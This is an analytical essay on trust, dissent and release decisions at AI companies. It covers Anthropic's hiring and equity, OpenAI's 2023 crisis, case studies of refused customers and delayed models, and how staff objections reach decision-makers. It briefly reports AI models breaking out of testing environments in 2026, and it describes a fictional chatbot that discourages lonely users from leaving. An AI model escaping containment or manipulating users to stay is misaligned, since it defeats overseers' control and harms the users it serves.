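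Staff can learn more from a decision in which the company gave something up. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and held it back, according to Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Holding Claude back is good evidence of sincerity, though Anthropic had only about 50 employees then and much less to lose than it has now.

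Amodei also asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He wants rivals to copy those practices, and says this has often led them to look more closely at Anthropic's policies (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). The request may also help inside Anthropic, because an employee who has written down why he joined will more easily notice if that reason disappears.

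### The question about worthless shares

Anthropic also tries to find out whether recruits would accept a costly decision. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked in this interview how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

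Accounts of the question vary. Some applicants remembered being asked about a crash in the share price, and others about safety decisions more generally that could reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the interview, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. One poster said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

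In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that an AI company might one day have to do something good for the world but bad for its profits, such as withholding a model that was both very dangerous and very lucrative. Its leaders would then face angry employees and investors asking what had happened to their shares, and some of these people might leak dangerous information. He therefore advised companies to choose staff and investors who are likely to support such a decision, and to tell staff in advance what dangers may arise, what the company might do about them and why.

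Karnofsky disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic himself. His argument does not depend on who made it, but his family stood to gain if people accepted that a careful AI company could also be commercially successful.

He seems right that unprepared staff can make a hard decision impossible, but it is less clear how well a company can prepare them. Job candidates have a strong incentive to give the answer the company wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Even a sincere answer can stop being true as the shares become more valuable. Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* cites a New York Times analysis which found that an employee granted options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now hold about $66 million on average once it vests.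 When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore. At that value, a safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee $4 million on paper.

Anthropic's founders have encouraged staff to give part of their shares to charity, and the company matches what they pledge. When Vendrov was hired, the recruiter asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had, and he was unsure whether the offer depended on his saying yes. A pledge should make personal wealth less of a motive, but an employee who plans to spend $30 million on fighting malaria may be even more reluctant to lose it than one who plans to spend it on luxuries.

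A listed company also can't choose its investors, since anyone can buy the shares. Anthropic's seven founders have dealt with this by keeping 50.1% of the votes through a special class of stock, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily punish the founders for a costly safety decision or a reckless one.

### How OpenAI's leaders lost trust

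On 17 November 2023, nine months after Karnofsky's post, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a costly decision for which it had prepared nobody. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and within five days he was back as chief executive with a mostly new board.

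The letter may show that staff trusted Altman, but they had other reasons to sign it. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have failed if the company had fallen apart. Staff also had little reason to trust the board, because most of them hardly knew its members and it would not explain its decision to remove Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the removal and then signed the letter.

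People still disagree about whether the board was right. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published the full report. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted against Altman, said on a podcast that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that the review had found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. In a deposition that became public in 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The memo relied heavily on material from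 Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had created the team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Altman answered that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Leike had been disagreeing with the leadership for quite some time, so he does not seem to have been afraid to speak, but he had stopped expecting them to act on what he said. He soon moved to Anthropic.

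On the day Leike explained his departure, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, though he could have lost most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do, but staff then had to doubt either his honesty or his attention to how the company treated people who left.

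These agreements also kept former employees from telling current staff why they had left, and the former employees' silence might have looked like contentment.

OpenAI dropped the provision within a week and released most former employees from their promises. In September 2024 it gave a board committee, which no longer included Altman, the power to delay a release over safety concerns, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. These changes gave staff more protection and the board a formal check on leaders.

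In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly described a "culture of recklessness and secrecy", in the words of a New York Times report quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024). In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to hear their objections to a plan to end the nonprofit parent's control of OpenAI's business. They said leaders had repeatedly told staff that this control was essential to the mission. The next month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

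By autumn 2026, the evidence on whether speaking up was safe had become mixed. Korbak and colleagues say that staff could disagree openly until OpenAI dismissed the three of them. If they are right, the company had rebuilt some of its staff's trust that they could speak safely, but could lose it again through a few dismissals that it would not fully explain.

### Does trust replace checking?

Anthropic's supporters argue that trust lets a company act quickly. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes the company's published values, which say that a shared mission "allows us to act swiftly together". Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* credits this mission-driven culture with part of the company's productivity, noting that about 2,000 employees launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026.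 Trust should also help with hard decisions, because a leader who must stop a launch immediately has no time to persuade thousands of people first.

The evidence that trust speeds up decisions is mostly about shipping products, which staff usually want to do anyway. Cases where trust made possible a safety decision that required sacrifices are harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were pausing some evaluations after their models broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's leaders did this despite the company's turmoil since 2023. The failed dismissal of Altman is better evidence for the supporters, because it shows how fast a decision can collapse when staff do not trust the people who made it.

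Critics reply that people who trust their leaders stop checking them. Some evidence from colleagues supports this, though it is only correlational. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students and found that members who trusted each other more monitored each other less. Teams with high trust performed worse when their members also worked very independently. Employees usually know less about a chief executive's work than about a teammate's, which makes checking both more useful and harder.

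Several writers describe Anthropic's staff as unusually devoted. Palazzolo's *The Cult of Anthropic* reports that some researchers call them "cultish", and people close to the company told Bloomberg Opinion's columnist that employees profess to have faith in Amodei. Former employees quoted by NDTV said it was difficult to contradict the house view on existential risk when talking to other staff. "Cult" is an easy insult for any group with strong beliefs, so the former employees' remark is more useful because it describes a specific difficulty.

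One can make a more serious criticism while accepting that Amodei is sincere. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after only four months, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), its report on his departure. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money to say this, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

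On this view, leaders can compromise on safety while still being honest and caring about it. Suppose Anthropic's leaders believe that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. This belief gives them a reason to release the next model a little early, then to shorten a test that would have lost them the lead, and then to take money from an investor they would once have refused. Staff who check only whether their leaders are sincere will approve every step, because the leaders sincerely hold the belief behind each one.

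Amodei has acknowledged this kind of pressure. In an unusually candid 2025 message to staff that WIRED published, he explained why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states despite his worries about authoritarian governments. He wrote that potential investors in future rounds could gain "some soft power" over the company, and that Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for concessions. According to Znews, Anthropic later investigated a leak of his views on Middle Eastern funding and dismissed the employee it identified as the source. A company may reasonably dismiss someone for leaking, but staff had to take his promise to hold firm on trust.

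Spoken assurances are especially hard to check. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Some employees later said holding back had been a strategy at the time, not a commitment. Moskovitz may have misunderstood Amodei, or Amodei may have let him believe there was a commitment. Without a written record, neither outsiders nor most of the staff can tell which happened.

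Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, after an outsider revealed them, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that they conflicted with the company's mission and that it had been removing them. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on that point. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his had very explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. Staff trust in the leaders' intentions had apparently not been enough to prevent these secret agreements.

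Anthropic's leaders and staff have replied to such criticism. Amodei says the company is imperfect but is trying to do the right thing, and that it has given up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, but Axios points out that Claude then became the most popular app in American app stores, so the refusal may have gained it enough business to make up for the loss. Karnofsky's post suggests asking whether a company that only wanted commercial success could have justified the same decision. Such a company would have found it harder to justify holding back Claude in 2022 than refusing the Pentagon, so the 2022 decision is better evidence of Anthropic's commitment to its mission.

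One Anthropic employee, answering a long list of accusations online, said that many of the factual claims were wrong and that they would have quit and spoken out years ago if they had agreed with them. This is some evidence that the company's leaders can be trusted, because employees see more than critics do. But people who lose trust tend to leave, so those who remain will usually think better of their leaders than those who left. Wealth may also affect employees' judgement, although it could make some of them more independent, since someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign.

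The supporters are right if trust means believing that it is safe to speak, because more people will then report what they find, which makes checking easier. If it means believing that leaders will act well, the critics are right, because checking then feels like an insult or a waste of time. A company can freely encourage its staff to believe that speaking is safe, but how far they trust its leaders to act well should depend on the leaders' record. McCandlish seems to accept some of this, since in the same 2024 reply he asked outsiders to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers".

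Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he thought it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Staff cannot check what he believes, but they could ask him at the next all-hands meeting which test results would change his mind, and keep a copy of his answer.

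## Outside speakers who have made release or customer decisions

Few people at an AI company have turned away a customer or held back a finished model. Staff can ask their own leaders what it was like, but leaders have to defend the company's choices, and they also decide who gets promoted. An outsider who has made such a decision can often talk about it more freely, and staff can ask awkward questions without worrying about their jobs.

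A practitioner speaker is an outsider, invited to talk to staff, who was personally responsible for a release or customer decision. Examples include a former executive who delayed a model, a member of a committee that refused a contract, or someone from another industry, such as a hospital director who withdrew a popular device. People who only gave advice don't count, because they did not have to answer for the result.

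Other outsiders can teach things that a practitioner can't. Suppose a company is considering whether to sell face recognition to a police force. An academic expert can explain why the error rate is higher for some groups of people and whether the company's tests would detect this. A critic can argue that the police shouldn't have the tool even if it never made a mistake. A man arrested because of a false match can describe what the mistake did to his life. A hired evaluator can examine the product and recommend changes. When Google was developing a tool that recognises celebrities in media companies' archives, it commissioned the non-profit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess the tool's effect on human rights. According to Google, BSR warned that the tool could end up being used for surveillance, and the product team adopted its recommendations, which included limiting the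 tool to vetted customers.

A practitioner who once turned down a police force as a customer can tell the company how hard the customer pushed, what was still unknown at the deadline, and what was lost by refusing. But they may know little about error rates and may never have met anyone the product harmed, so a company that invites only practitioners will miss a lot.

### What companies have done

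By December 2018, six months after it published its AI Principles, Google had held eight sessions of an AI Ethics Speaker Series with 11 outside experts. Google said the experts came from different countries and professions and covered topics ranging from bias in language processing to the use of AI in criminal justice. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) mentions several series with internal and external experts on fairness, explainability, privacy and security. By 2021, Google also had a bi-weekly series of technical talks. The only speaker it named from that series was Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, who spoke about detecting and mitigating algorithmic bias.

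A subject expert is the right person to ask about these topics. Some of the unnamed speakers may also have made release or customer decisions, but Google did not present them that way. From 2020 it held a quarterly roundtable with academics and leaders of community organisations, who Google said spoke for people likely to bear the consequences of AI. The roundtable included critics and something close to affected people, but again no obvious practitioners.

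In April 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a conference at Stanford University which customers his company had refused and why. He had helped to make those decisions, or at least answered for them, but he was speaking in public and not to another developer's staff. The FBI agent Vendrov heard at an Anthropic all-hands was an invited outsider, but he spoke about espionage. Companies have little reason to announce who has spoken to their staff, so private talks by people who have made such decisions may be more common than published accounts suggest.

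Doctors routinely do something similar in morbidity and mortality conferences, where they present cases that went badly to colleagues who will face similar ones. *Good Saves*, an article on training in emergency medicine, notes that the body that accredits American residency programmes has required these conferences since 1983. The presenters are usually colleagues rather than outsiders, but they discuss decisions they were responsible for. After four decades, the format still varies widely, and efforts to keep presenters from feeling persecuted often have only moderate success. But residents who take responsibility for a mistake and discuss it in a formal setting report lasting changes in how they practise.

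### Why a first-hand account might help

One reason to invite speakers who have made release or customer decisions is that written principles don't settle how to weigh one good against another. Google said in 2020 that balancing its principles was one of the hardest parts of applying them.

If a text can't teach this weighing, the obvious alternative is to learn it from cases. Neal, Godley and colleagues (2006), in *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, found signs that trainees learned to make decisions partly from rules and partly from remembered examples. Google also seems to believe that people can learn from examples. Its reviewers keep a library of past decisions and search it for precedents, and employees on its ethics fellowship write fictional scenarios to add to it.

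A library of written cases costs less than a speaker and is always available, so the argument for inviting speakers depends on whether someone who was there can convey the pressure, the missing information and what the decision sacrificed better than a document can. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) contains a fairly good written case for testing this, about Imagen, a model that generates images from text. Google at first stopped even its own testers from generating images of people. The testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' models allowed it. Researchers then made 20,000 synthetic images of faces, showed that existing software could recognise and block the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the ban for internal use. Google still decided not to release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to depict people with lighter skin and to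 follow gender stereotypes about jobs.

The document records some of the pressure, but not who wanted to release Imagen or what Google expected to lose by waiting while competitors went ahead. Staff could ask a speaker about both. In *Prehospital major incident management*, a qualitative study of emergency work, incident commanders suggested that sharing experiences of real disasters adds something that lessons-learned sessions, which focus on technical and organisational matters, usually leave out. This is only their opinion, though it is based on experience of the work.

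The last claim is the most doubtful: that staff who hear about somebody else's decision will make better decisions of their own.

### Do other people's cases improve one's own choices?

Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, tested a version of this claim on 59 experienced firefighters training for incident command. They wrote case studies based on real events. One group studied incidents in which commanders made errors with severe consequences, while the other studied the same incidents managed without errors. The results gave "some support" to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes. Bledow, Carette and colleagues (2017) report in *Learning from others' failures* that the firefighters who read about errors were better at identifying problems on a later task and chose more adequate courses of action.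 Everyone in the experiment got stories, so it can't show that stories work better than a lecture or nothing.

Bledow and colleagues ran a similar experiment on management training with 50 students. They randomly assigned the students to hear either five recorded stories about success or five about failure, told by actors playing managers. In one pair of stories with the same lesson, an entrepreneur wants to sell expensive coffee near a university. The successful entrepreneur pays for market research, learns that students won't pay the prices, and opens in the city centre instead. The unsuccessful one skips the research and has to close after a few months.

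Afterwards the students answered questions about a fictional advertising agency. Those who had heard about failures used an average of 9.35 elements of the training in their answers, compared with 7.47 for those who had heard about successes. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67, p = 0.02), which is large for an hour of listening. The two groups used about the same amount of knowledge from outside the training, so the failure group probably wasn't just more talkative.

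This evidence is limited. The sample was small, the students took the test in the same session, and its problems closely matched the stories. For instance, one story was about a conversation with an employee whose customers kept complaining, and one test question was about how to dismiss an employee. The students also had to write down what they could learn from each story after hearing it. Those who heard about failures wrote more, and this extra thinking seems to explain most of their advantage. A company that fills the hour with talk and leaves no time for reflection may lose much of the benefit.

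The failure stories also worked better for students who already thought people can learn from mistakes. An engineer who hears about a disastrous launch and concludes the speaker was foolish will probably learn less.

Studies conflict on whether people learn more from others' failures than from others' successes. Bledow and colleagues cite a study of 71 heart surgeons and more than 6,500 operations, in which surgeons learned more from others' failures. But *Good Saves* summarises an experiment by the psychologists Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach in which people learned equally well from both. The surgeons were also learning about an operation they performed themselves, whereas staff at an AI company may hear about a customer quite unlike any of their own.

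A good story could even make people worse at spotting a new problem. In their third experiment, Neal and colleagues told trainees about the kinds of conditions in which a decision rule does not apply. They expected this to help, but the trainees fixated on those conditions and became worse at recognising others. Similarly, staff who have heard a vivid talk about biased face recognition may check their next product carefully for bias but fail to notice that it would let a violent man find his former wife.

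These studies, and the one in which students who recognised the emissions scandal refused to repeat it, suggest that a story can help people with a similar problem soon afterwards. None of them tested whether a talk improves a decision about a different product a year later.

### Four cases that a speaker could explain

The best-documented customer decision is one that Google Cloud made in 2020. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report, draws on an interview with Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee responsible for the decision. In September 2020 a financial company approached Google, suggesting that AI could judge people's creditworthiness better than other methods. Besides accepting or refusing the work, Google could presumably have offered something narrower, such as a tool that approved loans but left every rejection to a person.

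Google already sold banks AI tools for tasks such as detecting abnormal transactions, so it knew that the work suited it. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. It also knew that the system would have to learn from past lending, so it might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. Google could not know how biased the finished system would be, because nobody had built it. It also could not know whether the client's existing methods were any fairer.

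After weeks of discussion, the committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously in October to refuse. It also decided to skip all creditworthiness deals until it could resolve these concerns, and told the sales team that Google still hoped to develop such products someday. Euronews does not report what the client did next. If the client bought a similar system from a less careful supplier, the refusal may have protected Google's reputation without helping borrowers.

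A member of that committee could tell staff much more. A unanimous vote after weeks of discussion suggests that some members changed their minds, and staff could ask which argument persuaded them. They could also ask whether anyone proposed testing the system on the client's old data first, and how the salespeople took the news.

Microsoft has refused some sales of facial recognition and agreed to others. A California police agency wanted to scan faces "anytime they pulled anyone over", as GeekWire quotes Smith. Microsoft had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men, and it refused because it concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often, according to The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019). Weiss (2019) adds that Microsoft also refused to put the technology in the capital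 of a country that the campaign group Freedom House rates as not free, but sold it to an American prison, a more contained setting. The distinction is defensible, but prisoners can't avoid the cameras any more than the capital's residents could, and someone who was involved could explain why Microsoft sold to the prison anyway.

Fourteen months later, a day after Amazon announced a one-year ban, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell facial-recognition technology to any American police department until there was a national law (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). A candid speaker could say whether Microsoft's earlier refusal had led to this policy or the company was mainly keeping up with its competitors.

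In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a replica. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps the model was never very dangerous. Someone who took part in the decision could not settle which explanation is right, but could say what evidence would have made OpenAI stop at the August version.

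OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. In September 2026, it limited who could use the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. A company that limits access this way has to decide which defenders to trust, and everyone else has to defend themselves without the tool. Current staff at other developers can probably learn more from the Astra decision than from GPT-2, but the people who made that decision are much less free to talk.

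Anthropic put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million by keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have switched suppliers, but the government's response was far harsher than the company might have expected. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. Days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology. One of Anthropic's negotiators could tell staff at other companies how to plan for a customer who threatens both to ban a product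 and to force the company to supply it.

The courts then disagreed with each other. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless". But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a broader law, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that relies on Bloomberg Law. The majority accepted that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Lin's ruling appeared to remain in force.

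### Reasons for doubt

The Anthropic case shows how an outcome can distort the lesson people draw from a decision. A speaker from the company could have described the decision as vindicated in early September but would have had a more worrying story by the end of the month, even though the decision dated from February. People who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. If an audience hears the outcome first, it will probably judge the decision by its result and learn little about how to decide before the result is known.

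Speakers also tend to look good in their own stories. Google's and Microsoft's own executives made their companies' refusals public, and they chose cases in which their committees looked careful. Accounts can also get simple facts wrong. Euronews reports that IBM's ethics board turned down a client who wanted face recognition to spot fevers early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and that IBM left the face-recognition business six months later. But IBM announced its exit in June 2020, only about three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. This seems to be a miscount, since nobody had a reason to lie about the timing, but people do have reasons to lie about who opposed a launch.

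Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. Google has not named its financial client, Microsoft has not named the foreign city, and much of the exchange between Anthropic and the Pentagon is classified or disputed in court. Lawyers may also worry when people from competing companies discuss which customers to refuse, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A speaker can avoid some of these problems by choosing an older case or changing the client's details, but changing too many details removes what made the case useful to hear.

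Money can influence both the speaker and the host. A consultant may want to sell the company a review process, and a competitor's executive may exaggerate the dangers of a market his own company wants to enter. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that he thought it unrealistic to expect companies' ethics committees to become transparent and independent. The same doubt applies to their guest lists, because a company will be more comfortable inviting an executive who once delayed a launch by three weeks than one who resigned because nobody would delay it. The company could let staff choose some of the speakers and ask each speaker to say at the start what they stand to gain.

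All of these problems are manageable. The objection that talks change nothing is harder to answer. Someone can be deeply moved by a talk and still approve a launch the next day, and Google's counts of sessions and speakers don't measure whether the talks had any effect. Listeners may have no decision to make for months, or no authority to make one. The training research does little to answer the objection, because its participants had a task to do immediately afterwards. This suggests that a company should invite a speaker when a team is about to make a decision of its own, and should design the session around that decision.

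### A session that withholds the ending

Armies have long taught decision-making by studying past decisions as they looked before anyone knew the result. Fire Engineering's *Learning the Lessons* describes the traditional staff ride, in which officers rode horses to an old battlefield such as Shiloh and studied what was happening when commanders made particular choices. An AI company can study decisions in much the same way in a meeting room.

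Suppose the speaker sat on Google's credit committee and the audience is a team that must soon decide whether to sell a tool for screening tenants. Before the session, the speaker and an organiser write two pages containing only what the committee knew in October 2020, leaving out the vote. If the speaker still has access to dated documents, they check the pages against them to limit hindsight and self-justification.

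Everyone reads the two pages and privately chooses to accept the client, refuse, or accept on stated conditions. They also write down their main reason and the missing fact they most want to know. The organiser shows the totals without names.

Some evidence supports having people commit to a choice first. *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, a randomised trial, compared ways of teaching people to read CT scans. Learners who practised on difficult cases got 51.4% of them wrong, against 15.8% for those who practised on easy ones. Making more errors in practice led to higher scores later on unfamiliar cases but made no difference on familiar ones. The comparison is loose because a customer decision, unlike a scan, may not have a right answer. But Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found that people learned least from their own failures,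 perhaps because failure hurt their pride and they stopped paying attention. Keeping the choices anonymous should help.

The audience then questions the speaker, who answers only from what the committee knew at the time. "We never found out" is a useful answer, and staff should hear it often. After the audience chooses again, the speaker reveals the decision, the argument that came closest to reversing it, and what the company gave up. Somebody who wanted the opposite result, perhaps a former salesperson who lost the deal, gets equal time to reply. The speaker describes the outcome last and says which parts nobody knows, such as what happened to the people who applied to that lender for a loan.

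For the final half hour, the team discusses its own tenant-screening tool. Each person names one way it differs from the credit case, because Neal's trainees made mistakes by looking only for the exceptions they had been taught. For instance, a landlord may reject a family that has nowhere else to go that week, while someone refused a loan can often wait. The team then writes down one question it can't answer and sends it to whoever will decide.

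If the company can hold a second session, it should choose a case that ended in approval, because an audience that has heard only about refusals might assume that being careful always means refusing. Microsoft's ethics panel debated for more than two years whether to release software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also be used to impersonate a politician. In February 2021 Microsoft released it with conditions, including verified consent from the person whose voice it copied. A speaker from the panel could explain what the delay achieved for the people waiting to regain their speech.

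## From a staff objection to a company decision

If a speaker convinces an engineer that her team's launch is a mistake, the engineer still has to get her objection to somebody who can stop it. Whether she can depends on the company's decision rights, meaning its rules on whom it consults, who decides and who can block a decision. If a company hasn't written these rules down, the most senior person in the meeting usually decides.

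The rules also need a default for when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with a new danger. If a launch goes ahead unless somebody proves it dangerous, an engineer with a reasonable worry and no proof probably won't be able to stop it, however many people listen to her.

### One objection under four arrangements

In a fictional example, a team wants to give a companion chatbot a memory. Its tester has found that in long conversations the chatbot discourages users from leaving, but the launch tests contain only short ones. She wants a longer test, which would delay the launch by two weeks.

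If staff have only a right to be heard, a tester can raise her objection to a chatbot at the launch meeting, the head of product can thank her, and the chatbot can still launch on Thursday. He may have missed her point because her manager's summary for the meeting had reduced it to "some concerns about tone". Or he may have understood it and had a good answer. Nobody can tell which, because he didn't have to answer her.

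Now suppose he must answer in writing before the launch. He has to explain why short tests are enough, or why the risk is worth taking, and the tester can show his answer to a colleague who knows more than either of them. But he can still write "we take this seriously and will monitor it", which doesn't address her objection, or hand the task to a deputy who has no power to change the plan. A better rule would still let him launch, but he would first have to state which of her facts he accepts, why he is going ahead anyway, and what result would make him switch the memory off.

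Some companies let a named person or group block a release, as OpenAI does with its board committee. If the fictional company's head of safety can block a release, the tester has to convince only her. However, her power may cover only weapons and cyberattacks, which would exclude a chatbot that is clingy with lonely people. She may also be saving her influence for something worse, since she could lose her job if she blocked a launch every month. Other staff may stop looking for problems because they assume she will catch them.

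Finally, an outside body such as a regulator could decide. Its large advantage is that it loses no revenue if the chatbot launches late. But it depends on what the company sends, and if the company submits the short tests without the tester's note, the regulator may approve the chatbot without learning that anyone objected. The tester would therefore need the right to write to the regulator herself. The regulator may also take eight months to reply, or have no authority over companionship.

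A company can combine these arrangements. Written answers take little enough effort to use for most serious objections, and they help a regulator or a head of safety see what the argument was about. A power to block is more burdensome, so it makes most sense for harms the company couldn't undo. Even this power can fail, as it did in the Challenger disaster.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster, and the engineers feared the cold would make them too stiff to seal in time. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had leaked past a seal. Thiokol's managers at first supported the engineers and advised NASA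 not to launch below 53°F.

NASA's booster managers challenged this advice on a conference call. One said he was appalled by it but would not launch against it, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. The company asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, made their case again. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

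Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that engineers normally had to show a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Lund described the same reversal. NASA had asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness".

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The people on the call were comparing only the flights that had shown damage. One of these had launched at 75°F (24°C) with a leaking seal, which seemed to show that cold was not the problem. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found heat damage to O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300 (35 ÷ 10,626). This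 somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data. Still, an engineer with the full list of flights could have found the pattern by hand that evening.

The objection failed at two points. First, Thiokol's managers gave up their veto, and the commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. When Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, a manager in Utah signed it. Second, NASA's booster managers didn't tell the officials who made the final launch decision that the engineers had objected.

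In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that NASA's culture required more rigorous numbers than the engineers had the night before the launch. She rejects the popular view that managers knowingly gambled with lives. If she is right, more conscientious managers might have made the same decision, and the default of launching mattered more than the managers' characters.

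NASA redesigned the joint and set up a separate safety office. But in January 2003, after foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, managers again expected engineers to prove there was a danger, according to the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

### The GPT-4o update

The OpenAI employees who thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt "off" had much the same difficulty as Boisjoly, because they had only an impression and the test results were good.

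OpenAI explains that its safety evaluations could block a model's launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Expert testers also did what the company informally called "vibe checks", which apparently entitled them to be heard but not to block a launch.

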